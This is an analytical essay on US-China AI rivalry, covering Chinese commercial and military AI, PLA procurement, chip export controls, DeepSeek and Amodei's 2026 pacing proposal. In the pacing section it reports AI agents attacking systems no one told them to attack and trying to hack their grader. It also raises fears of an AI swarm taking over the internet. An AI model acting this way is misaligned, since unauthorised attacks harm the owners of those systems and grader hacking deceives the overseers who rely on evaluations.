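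He is right that the state has this power, and Graylin, who argues for the commercial explanation, agrees that it can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. To tell whether the Party is steering these companies towards AGI, we need to look at cases where they gave up money on its orders, and at what those orders pushed them towards. The restrictions on H200s and the pressure to adapt models to Chinese chips are two such cases. Both pushed companies towards self-reliance, even though this slowed them down.

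State investors have more influence than these orders suggest. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that they have led some of the industry's largest funding rounds and that the terms of their investments now help determine what companies build. The engineer who spoke to afraw describes the government as a coordinator. He says Chinese companies protect their own interests, so someone with authority has to tell them to stop competing separately and agree on a direction for the next year. American companies would not tolerate this much direction, but so far it has mostly concerned applications and hardware.

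Remler's point holds for American security whatever motivates the companies. If the Chinese army asks Alibaba for a model, Alibaba will supply one, even though it built its models to rent out servers, so the US has a reason to worry about Chinese capabilities.

### What rivalry adds to commerce

| Explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Commerce is enough | Price cuts, Zhipu's installations, MiniMax's foreign sales, DeepSeek's shares for staff |
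| Hard to explain without rivalry | Limits on H200 imports, extra subsidies for Chinese computing power, advice not to visit the United States |
| Fits both | Open weights, the data-centre boom, ByteDance's shift to Chinese chips, the state's stake in DeepSeek |

The middle row lists almost entirely government decisions, and the bottom row mostly company decisions. A company that fears losing its American supplier will buy Chinese chips to protect its revenue. This also carries out Beijing's policy, so it is impossible to tell from the company's purchases which motive came first.

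Open weights are ambiguous in another way. China became the leading supplier of many goods by selling adequate products very cheaply until competitors gave up, and American Affairs warns that AI could follow the same path. Free models would then be a way to take markets from competitors. The Chinese government could welcome that result even if Alibaba didn't intend it.

Liang fits none of the three rows well. He believes machine intelligence is the one problem worth working on, and he isn't maximising profit or describing his goal as beating the United States. That belief would probably have led him to build DeepSeek even without American export controls, and he would have had more chips.

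Chinese officials already had mixed motives in 2017, when they hoped that AI would drive growth and help close the technological gap with the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI that year. In 2025, private AI investment was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Private investors would presumably invest more in China if they believed it was about to win a race for the most valuable technology ever made.

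### Scarce chips: constraint or choice

A shortage of advanced chips could also explain most of the evidence that China prefers applications to AGI. Companies that can't get enough of these chips will work on cheap, efficient models and useful products even if they would rather pursue AGI.

Suppose one Chinese laboratory wants AGI above all and another wants only customers. Each has 20,000 advanced chips while its American rivals have 400,000, which is about what Liang's ratio implies. Neither can train the largest model, so both will try to get more from each chip, release a good, cheap model and sell access to it. An observer can't tell from their products which laboratory has which goal. If each received another 380,000 chips, the first would start a very large training run and the second would serve more users.

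An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* says DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets because it can't buy the best American hardware. Its small budget is therefore weak evidence of small ambitions.

According to Rhodium, Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba, which makes some of its own and has more data centres abroad, could keep spending. Supplies improved in 2026, and Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in the whole of 2025. So its modest spending in 2025 was due to a shortage rather than a judgment that AI needed less computing. But the new spending doesn't show that Tencent wants AGI, because the same servers can run an assistant inside WeChat, its messaging app. The China Finance 40 Forum's figure of $60 billion for models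 combines training with everyday use, so it doesn't show which of them got the extra computing power.

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told The New York Times that in the long run financing would probably limit Chinese AI more than chips would. Chinese laboratories earn little, and the companies behind them depend on household spending that is growing slowly. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, fell 43 per cent between late July and late November, and shares in Zhipu and MiniMax dropped to about a tenth of their peak. If private money runs short, the government will have to decide whether to rescue the frontier laboratories, which it could afford to do. A decision to fund them heavily, or to let them shrink while still paying for chip factories, would be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than anything the companies have done so far.

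The scarcity argument applies much better to companies than to the state. Beijing's "Internet Plus" plan promoted AI in cars, factories and homes in 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls, and its industrial targets of 2017 also came before the controls. Chip scarcity therefore can't explain the state's original preference for applications. But nobody in 2017 had a chatbot to scale up, so officials who preferred applications then weren't turning down a visible path to AGI. They have been able to see one for only about four years, and China has been short of chips throughout.

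## Chinese military writing and procurement

Chinese companies build AI mostly to make money, but one of their customers, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), buys it for reasons that have little to do with profit. Chinese officers and defence engineers write a great deal about American military AI, so their articles are a good source on what Chinese strategists believe about American intentions. The PLA's public tenders give some idea of whether those beliefs affect what it does.

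### The United States as yardstick and model

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) covers 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of the articles, which total more than 800,000 characters. Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University reviewed every article and used software to count words and find the words that appear next to "USA".

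Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The writers measured China's progress against America's and recommended copying American ideas and practices. Many thought China was behind the United States, and some thought it was also behind Israel and Russia.

Word counts measure attention rather than fear, since an army that wanted to improve would study the strongest army in the world whatever it thought of that army's intentions. The anxiety is clearer in the arguments themselves. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen its lead over potential opponents, and warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University had gone further in 2016. He thought an army could recover from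 a late start in machinery or information technology, but perhaps not in AI, because a war might come first: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". This is close to Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent lead, except that Hu was worried about losing a war and did not mention AGI.

Chinese military writers had good American evidence for some of their views. Chinese interest in military AI rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset" in late 2014, a plan to preserve America's military advantage with new technology. Chinese strategists correctly understood it as an attempt to stay ahead of China and Russia, so this was another spiral without much misperception.

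Zeng thinks Beijing is as anxious as Washington. Americans mostly worry about losing their lead, while the Chinese authors want to close a gap. He warns that the two anxieties could reinforce each other until the fear of conflict causes one.

His sample probably exaggerates the alarm, since people who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it. Two exceptions, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Some authors also had something to gain. Wang's employer makes military electronics, and an army research fund supported the most cited article in the sample.

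### AlphaGo

The most cited article is about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hu and his co-authors explained how AlphaGo worked and what similar methods might do for military command.

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) reports that the PLA took AI's success at Go and poker as evidence that AI might be useful in wargames. Go is an imperfect model of war because both players can see the whole board, whereas poker players hide their cards. A Chinese wargaming system, AlphaWar, later drew on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned to play the computer game StarCraft II.

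The best evidence that AlphaGo changed what the PLA wrote comes from Wenquan Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*. It analyzes more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using synthetic control, a method that combines other data series into a comparison series that behaved like the real one before an event. Any later gap between the two is treated as the event's effect. To use invented numbers, if the comparison series predicts 25 articles on military AI in a year and the PLA publishes 60, the other 35 are attributed to the event. Xiao found a significant increase after AlphaGo, and concluded from the texts that Chinese military researchers had treated DeepMind's ability as a signal of American AI power.

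This is stronger evidence than a list of dates, because comparison with the twin removes trends that affect all the series alike. It is worse at separating the effect of AlphaGo from that of other AI news at about the same time, such as the two White House strategy papers of October 2016. More articles also don't necessarily mean more weapons.

Chinese researchers who treated DeepMind as an arm of the American state exaggerated Washington's control over Google. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and it built AlphaGo to play a board game. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after its staff protested. But Americans also counted AlphaGo as a national achievement, and an article in Lawfare called it "a high-profile demonstration of the sophistication of U.S. AI". The Chinese view also became more accurate when Google, in February 2025,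 dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. A PLA social media account said the decision "could pose immeasurable risks to the world", according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American think tank RAND.

AlphaGo's influence on China's national AI plan, which came 16 months after Lee's defeat, is harder to establish. Some analysts call the match China's "Sputnik moment", but Zeng notes that Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016 and that the White House papers gave Beijing a more direct model. Analysts he cites found close similarities between those papers and the Chinese plan, from the main goals to detailed recommendations. AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and helped officials sell it, but it can't explain why most of the plan's targets concern the size of an industry.

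### American aims in recent army writing

Wang and colleagues reviewed officers' public statements and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. Xi wants the PLA to be a world-class force by mid-century, and the last stage of its modernisation is "intelligentisation", using AI to handle information and run weapons. Most of the articles are about kill chains, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Their subjects include recognising radar signals, guiding missiles and keeping drone swarms in formation.

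The clearest statement about American intentions comes from Shi Haiming and his colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, who warn that a "hegemonic country" will find it easier to intervene in other regions once it has widely deployed autonomous weapons. They presumably mean the United States, and the intervention that matters most to Beijing would be over Taiwan. Western critics of autonomous weapons make the same argument, so the Chinese version need not come from any special misunderstanding of America. The argument applies equally to China, which could attack Taiwan with fewer soldiers at risk.

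These articles also seem to have become more ambitious. In 2017 Wang Li feared a "huge generation gap" between China and the leading military powers. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same defence university as Shi, wrote of using AI to create a new generation gap with the armed forces of developed countries, presumably in China's favour. Two authors are too few to establish a trend, but Fu's phrase goes well beyond catching up.

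PLA writers worry about poor data, hallucinations, hidden backdoors, and officers who stop looking at anything the system does not show them. Wang and colleagues found much less discussion of AI escaping human control or causing a war to escalate. China's civilian standards committee does warn about loss of control, so the army and the regulators seem to discuss AI risks separately. Officers who rarely write about catastrophe are unlikely to press for a pause in AI development, although the decision would be the Party's.

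Some Chinese military writing discusses AGI. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has published an article on how AGI would change warfare, which a contributor to the forum LessWrong translated as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The article shows that the idea has reached Chinese officers, but it is weak evidence of a programme to build AGI, because armies think about many technologies they are not trying to build.

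### What the army is buying

Procurement notices are better evidence than essays, because the PLA expects to pay for what it requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on requests for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later papers.

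| What the PLA asked for | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Sonar analysis, 3D images of underwater objects, better torpedo homing | Finding American submarines, especially in a war over Taiwan |
| Combined satellite, drone and ship data | Tracking fleets |
| Algorithms for tracking satellites and interfering with their signals | Countering American space systems |
| Forecasts of political events, aids for allocating forces | Faster decisions, and less reliance on weak officers |
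| Deepfake systems and analysis of people's online behaviour | Influencing foreign opinion, including in Taiwan, and opinion in Tibet |
| Face recognition, cameras, phone inspection | Guarding bases and watching soldiers or civilians |

Some of the PLA's requests are very specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also wanted software to translate Ukrainian documents and a way to test encryption methods, apparently including one the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013.

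Probasco and colleagues do not give a total value for the contracts, but they say most are relatively small and many have deadlines of three to six months. They found no requests for major weapons systems. This looks like an army trying out many cheap tools, far from a Manhattan Project, although a secret programme would not appear in public requests for bids.

The number of notices depends heavily on how researchers count them. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searches more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligent", and flags 1,617 tenders, about 0.2 per cent of the records. CSET's larger figure comes from a longer list of keywords, a language model and a definition that includes data collection and smart manufacturing. Datenna has an interest in the subject too, because it sells this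 kind of data, but its narrow search makes the PLA's demand for AI look modest.

The main source on suppliers is CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study of 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from the same two years. Of the 1,560 winners, only 338 won more than once, so the PLA is evidently buying from far more than a few state arms makers. Beijing encourages this because it thinks closer ties with civilian firms will help the PLA match and then surpass the US military. The youngest companies often can't bid because many tenders require three years in business. They can still supply the PLA indirectly, as some notices call for the winning bidder to install models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

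### American forces, Taiwan and China's own needs

The purchases respond more to American military strength than to American AI programmes. Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, and American submarines could sink much of an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan. The PLA would therefore want better sonar analysis even if the United States had no AI programmes. Likewise, it wants to track and jam satellites because American forces depend on them.

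Other purchases respond to problems inside the PLA. Its own writers complain of the "five incapables", a list of things many officers cannot do well, including judging a situation, understanding orders from above and handling surprises. Software that proposes decisions is attractive to a leadership that doesn't trust its commanders. The cameras and phone inspections are for internal security, and an American pause would not affect them.

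Imitation probably drives some Chinese procurement as well. The United States has Maven, a system that helps officers find targets in large amounts of data, and the PLA is asking for tools that do similar work. But Israel and Ukraine have such systems too, and any modern army with thousands of sensors needs help interpreting their data. Without internal Chinese documents, nobody can tell how much of the PLA's demand comes from imitating Maven.

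The notices also have limits as evidence. They leave out classified contracts, which would cover the most important work. A notice records what a unit wanted, but not whether the product arrived or worked. Probasco and colleagues assumed that ocean research had a military purpose because the PLA was paying for it, even though mapping the seabed or predicting fog has peaceful uses. They also withheld the individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation.

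The journals also don't show whether the PLA has AI systems that speed up strikes. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it for faster strikes. Such systems may not exist yet, or the army may be keeping them secret. Chinese television reported in January 2026 that one operator at the defence university could control more than 200 drones, but state television has an incentive to choose its best footage.

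### How Chinese scholars describe mutual suspicion

Chinese academics who take part in unofficial talks with Americans describe the rivalry more evenly than the military journals do. In June 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays in English. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the collection that each side fears falling behind and sees the other's new deployments as pressure, so it spends more to keep up, and that the two could "win the race but lose security".

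But he also says this is "not simply" a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour. This is unusually frank for a Chinese scholar writing about China, and it counts against the idea that better information alone would reduce tensions. In the earlier worked example, both governments would have a private gain from racing, c, as well as doubts about each other.

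Qi also worries that if AI helped the stronger nuclear power find the other's missiles and submarines, the weaker one might decide it had to use its weapons before losing them. China is the weaker nuclear power, and Aschenbrenner has publicly predicted that superintelligence would let its owner find a rival's missiles and submarines. A Chinese strategist can therefore base this fear on published writing and need not project anything onto Americans.

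Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, puts more of the blame on language. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she argues that talk of a race leads officials to read defensive measures as offensive ones. She also fears that a government could mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack.

These essays are partly diplomacy. The collection came out a month after Xi and Trump agreed to start government talks on AI, and the centre does research for China's foreign ministry, among others. Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no similar request of Beijing. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in the collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the Five-Year Plan adopted that March contains the usual Chinese term for it. He does not tell foreign readers that the term's meaning is disputed. Qi's remark that both sides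 want to change the balance is more believable because it appears in a partly diplomatic collection.

### Where the commercial explanation stops

The PLA's demand for AI comes from a possible war with the United States over Taiwan and from the Party's concern with control at home. Commercial motives can't explain why the PLA wants to find submarines, though they explain Chinese consumer AI well and may explain why firms sell to the PLA. A camera maker that wins one PLA contract in two years, for example, is probably motivated by money.

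Even if every Chinese laboratory were an ordinary business, that would therefore answer only part of the American case. Much of what the PLA wants does not require a frontier model. Sonar classifiers and face recognition run on specialised software, so an agreement to slow the most powerful models would barely affect them. Chips matter more for the larger projects. The notices include requests for Nvidia and AMD products, and Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA. Although people from their centre helped to design those controls, the requests are real.

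Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that rivalry gets worse when governments cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. AlphaGo was built to play a board game, but Chinese officers saw military significance in it. DeepSeek releases its models for free, and PLA units have asked suppliers to install them.

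## Reactions to events

If beliefs about a rival drive policy, a government should change course when it learns something new about that rival. Several episodes since 2022 have given Washington or Beijing a reason to do so. These episodes provide a different kind of evidence from tenders and five-year plans, which record what a government wanted when officials wrote them.

These episodes are only rough experiments. Nobody can observe, for example, what Beijing would have spent without chip controls. Several possible causes also tend to occur at about the same time. Between 13 and 21 January 2025, the Biden administration published worldwide limits on chip exports, Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI and its partners announced a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion. To attribute American policy that spring to one of these events, an analyst would have to rule out the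 other three.

### Chip controls, tighter and looser

The October 2022 controls stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell, but Washington restricted those too in October 2023. It has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

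| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Limits on Nvidia's slower versions | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Block on sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 block | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, with conditions | Looser |
| November 2026 | Stricter rules for Asian data centres that rent to Chinese firms | Tighter |

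Both governments had settled views before the controls began. Beijing had wanted independence from foreign technology for decades. Three weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese officials who called the controls an attempt to hold their industry back were repeating what an American official had said in public.

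Whether the controls made China spend more depends on the baseline. China's state chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the fund had grown by the same proportion in the third round as in the second, it would have raised about 300 billion, and the actual figure was 15 per cent above that. But two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the 2019 round came five months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so the baseline may already include a reaction to American policy.

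Purchases of chipmaking equipment allow a better comparison, because the rest of the world can serve as a crude control group. According to the industry association SEMI, Chinese purchases rose 75 per cent, from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $49.6 billion in 2024. Purchases everywhere else fell by about 15 per cent. Yet Chinese purchases had already more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. Some of the later buying was also stockpiling by companies that expected further restrictions, which may have moved spending forward without adding to it. The controls probably sped up a policy that Beijing was already following.

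Looser export rules did not reverse the spiral. By the summer of 2026, some H200s had reached buyers including Tencent and ByteDance, with a 25 per cent surcharge. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told a House committee that the quantity was trivially small, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying the H200 anyway, so a spiral can continue even after the step that started it is eased.

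Chinese analysts sometimes see containment even where Washington is loosening its rules. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports and agreed to huge sales to the Middle East. A think tank tied to China's security ministry responded with an article on the "Trump 2.0 era" of AI containment (listed in Bishop, 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*). The think tank may have had grounds for this view, because the US Commerce Department had announced the same month that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world broke American rules.

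The department soon softened this to a warning about risks. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's reply that the policy was still discriminatory and that "tripping others won't make you run faster". The ministry then threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it. Chinese officials did not have to guess whether the US was hostile, because it was trying to stop Chinese companies from selling chips abroad.

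American restraint has not come mainly from greater trust either. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Xi used China's control of rare earths, metals that missiles and drones need, to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to block a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under sanctions. In September 2026 the administration was still declining to punish the companies it accused of distillation. Washington held back because China could retaliate, as one would expect if the conflict is real and both governments understand it.

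Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, testified to the Senate banking committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of export controls. If so, China's extra spending has not yet made up for what it lost, and Beijing has even more reason to keep spending.

### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 gave Americans new information about Chinese capabilities. DeepSeek had put the cost of training at about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Its figure covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, and that Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

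The investors who sold Nvidia shares thought that cheap models would need fewer chips, which is a judgment about demand for a product. People who thought the two countries were racing to AGI would have expected more chip orders, since a closer rival is a reason to speed up.

The American spending plans predate the DeepSeek shock. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. Stargate, the $500 billion project, became public on 21 January, one day after R1 came out, which was too soon for it to have been planned in response. Several companies raised their budgets in February, but demand for AI was also growing quickly by then, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase was due to DeepSeek.

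DeepSeek's R1 changed OpenAI's timetable. Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, as a company would in response to any strong rival. Two months later, OpenAI described DeepSeek to the US government as "state-controlled". OpenAI may have believed both descriptions, but it chose the one that suited each audience.

Calls for stricter export controls also came before R1. On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked for "strong export controls" in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). After R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

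If R1 had been a poor model, supporters of the controls could have said that the controls were working. Since they could have cited either result for the same policy, we can learn little from Amodei's reaction about whether evidence from China changes American minds. He did give a reason for his view, telling ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's future depended on how many chips it could get, and that he still worried about a race, particularly if the two countries were equally matched. His worry fits the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a narrow gap makes both sides careless.

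R1 had a clearer effect in Congress. One of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act explained the bill at a House hearing in June 2025, saying that DeepSeek had distilled American models and now had links to censorship, propaganda and the military, and that what seemed neutral was "in reality, a weapon for authoritarian control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would require advanced chips to report their location, making it harder for smugglers to divert them to China.

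The lawmaker had inferred the party's intentions from DeepSeek's capabilities. The inference has some support, since PLA units have asked suppliers to install DeepSeek models. But installing a free model, which the American army could also do, doesn't show that its makers built it as a weapon.

DeepSeek's release strengthened the political case for controls that people in Washington already wanted. The measured gap between the countries did not keep shrinking afterwards. 80,000 Hours still puts it at about six and a half months, despite an American advantage of roughly 16 to 1 in AI computing power.

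### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan presents the race as fact, stating that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies", as quoted by Common Dreams. It made official a view that Trump had held since at least January, when he ordered the plan, so Beijing learned little from it about American aims.

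The plan could still have weakened Chinese officials and scholars who want safety rules, because their opponents could now ask why China should regulate while the United States speeds up. There is little public evidence that it did. The State Council had dropped a draft AI law from its annual legislative programme in May 2025, two months before the plan, and the safety framework that warned of AI "competing with humanity for control" appeared two months after it. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on an AI law.

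This order of events fits a government with its own domestic reasons for regulating slowly. It does not rule out the other possibility, because ministries argue in private and safety advocates may have lost disputes that outsiders never heard about.

The two governments also made competing proposals for the rest of the world. Three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. American officials saw the Chinese offer of joint rules as a bid for control, and a year later Chinese officials saw an American proposal for restraint in much the same way.

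### Guardrails in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails". *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes this as one of the summit's few concrete results. Officials had last held talks on AI in May 2024, when, according to NDTV, the United States had a comfortable lead and China had not yet used rare earths as leverage against US chip controls. By 2026 Chinese models were closer to American ones and Beijing could hurt American manufacturers, so Washington had reasons to talk that did not depend on trusting China.

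Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, doubts that the two sides meant the same thing by guardrails. She says ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". China's safety framework covers threats to the state's ideology as well as loss of control over AI, which supports her view. If an American official agreed to joint work on safety, Chinese officials could ask for help restricting political content.

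Agreeing to discuss guardrails commits a government to very little, so both a frightened government and an aggressive one would do it, and their later actions matter more. Over the summer Beijing kept promoting its own governance proposals, and on 8 September American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. Neither government announced a limit on its own AI development. Supporters of cooperation in the United States kept pressing for it. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published a paper urging both sides to talk seriously about losing control of the most advanced models, while acknowledging how little the two governments trusted each other.

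### Amodei's pacing proposal

The best evidence of how each side treats restraint comes from September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He wrote that two developments, neither concerning China, had changed his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader assessing them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

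He proposed three steps:

- Every leading laboratory gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Laboratories in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to check compliance.

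He also asked Washington to increase its lead, because he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed. He wanted it to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad, and prevent distillation and the theft of models. He wrote that doing this well would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* put this passage near the top.

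Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay within two days. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump was publicly attacking the proposal at the time.

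A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of a hidden agenda to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. China Daily thought that Amodei, Altman and Musk also wanted friendly policies at home and continued enthusiasm from investors. It complained that their coordination resembled "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

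Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of what its leaders concluded from Amodei's essay, because officials could have written most of the reply before the essay appeared. ABC Color notes that the government says much the same when foreigners criticise its military spending, insisting that China's rise threatens nobody and that Washington wants to stop it.

Many Americans also objected to the proposal because they thought it would help China. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. An article by Leavy (2026) was headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Within a week, critics in Washington had described the essay as a gift to China, while critics in Beijing had described it as a plot against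 China.

### Was it a manoeuvre?

The Chinese critics are right that Amodei openly asked for the restrictions and expected them to slow China down. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator quoted by Global Times, sees a contradiction in wanting China's cooperation on pacing while trying to take away its chips. Any Chinese government would object, however sincere Amodei's worries about safety.

The evidence for a hidden agenda is much weaker. Amodei had been asking for strict chip controls since January 2025, and repeated the request in the summer of 2026 in a dispute about open-weight models. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on China had described America's present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei's new proposal in the September essay was to slow down his own company. He could have kept asking for controls without it, and holding China back doesn't require a slowdown.

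Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it kept running (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). By December, Amodei and Altman were saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had done real harm to his company's competitive position. These are their own accounts, and a company could slow one project while speeding up another.

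American critics doubt Anthropic too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that it encourages others to race by pursuing superintelligence itself. This criticism is better than the one about a hidden agenda because it doesn't assume that Amodei is lying.

A more serious weakness in the essay is that Amodei seems to judge American laboratories by their precautions and Chinese ones by what might go wrong. He wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*), meaning the risk that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. This claim is hard to reconcile with the essay's main example of danger, an American company's AI going out of control, or with Amodei's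 admission of less severe incidents at Anthropic.

Bauschard also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A large American lead intended to make pacing safe could therefore make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. Patell and Guest discuss the same danger in their work on how the United States might reassure China.

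Pacing also may not need such a large lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work closely. Besides distillation, these developers learn from published research, methods that Americans have already tried, and training materials they can buy.

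Chinese laboratories learn from American models, which makes it harder for China to overtake the United States if it slows down. If this learning puts Chinese laboratories six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the countries might barely change. Limits on computing power also slow progress less than people expect, because each improvement takes several times as much computing as the one before. If every step took ten times as much, for instance, a laboratory that gave up half its computing would lose only about 30 per cent of one step.

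ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while delaying releases might even widen the true gap. If that is right, Trump's fear of losing to China is exaggerated, and Amodei could ask for pacing without making it depend on tighter chip controls. Chinese suspicion would remain, because delaying American releases for safety would also slow China down.

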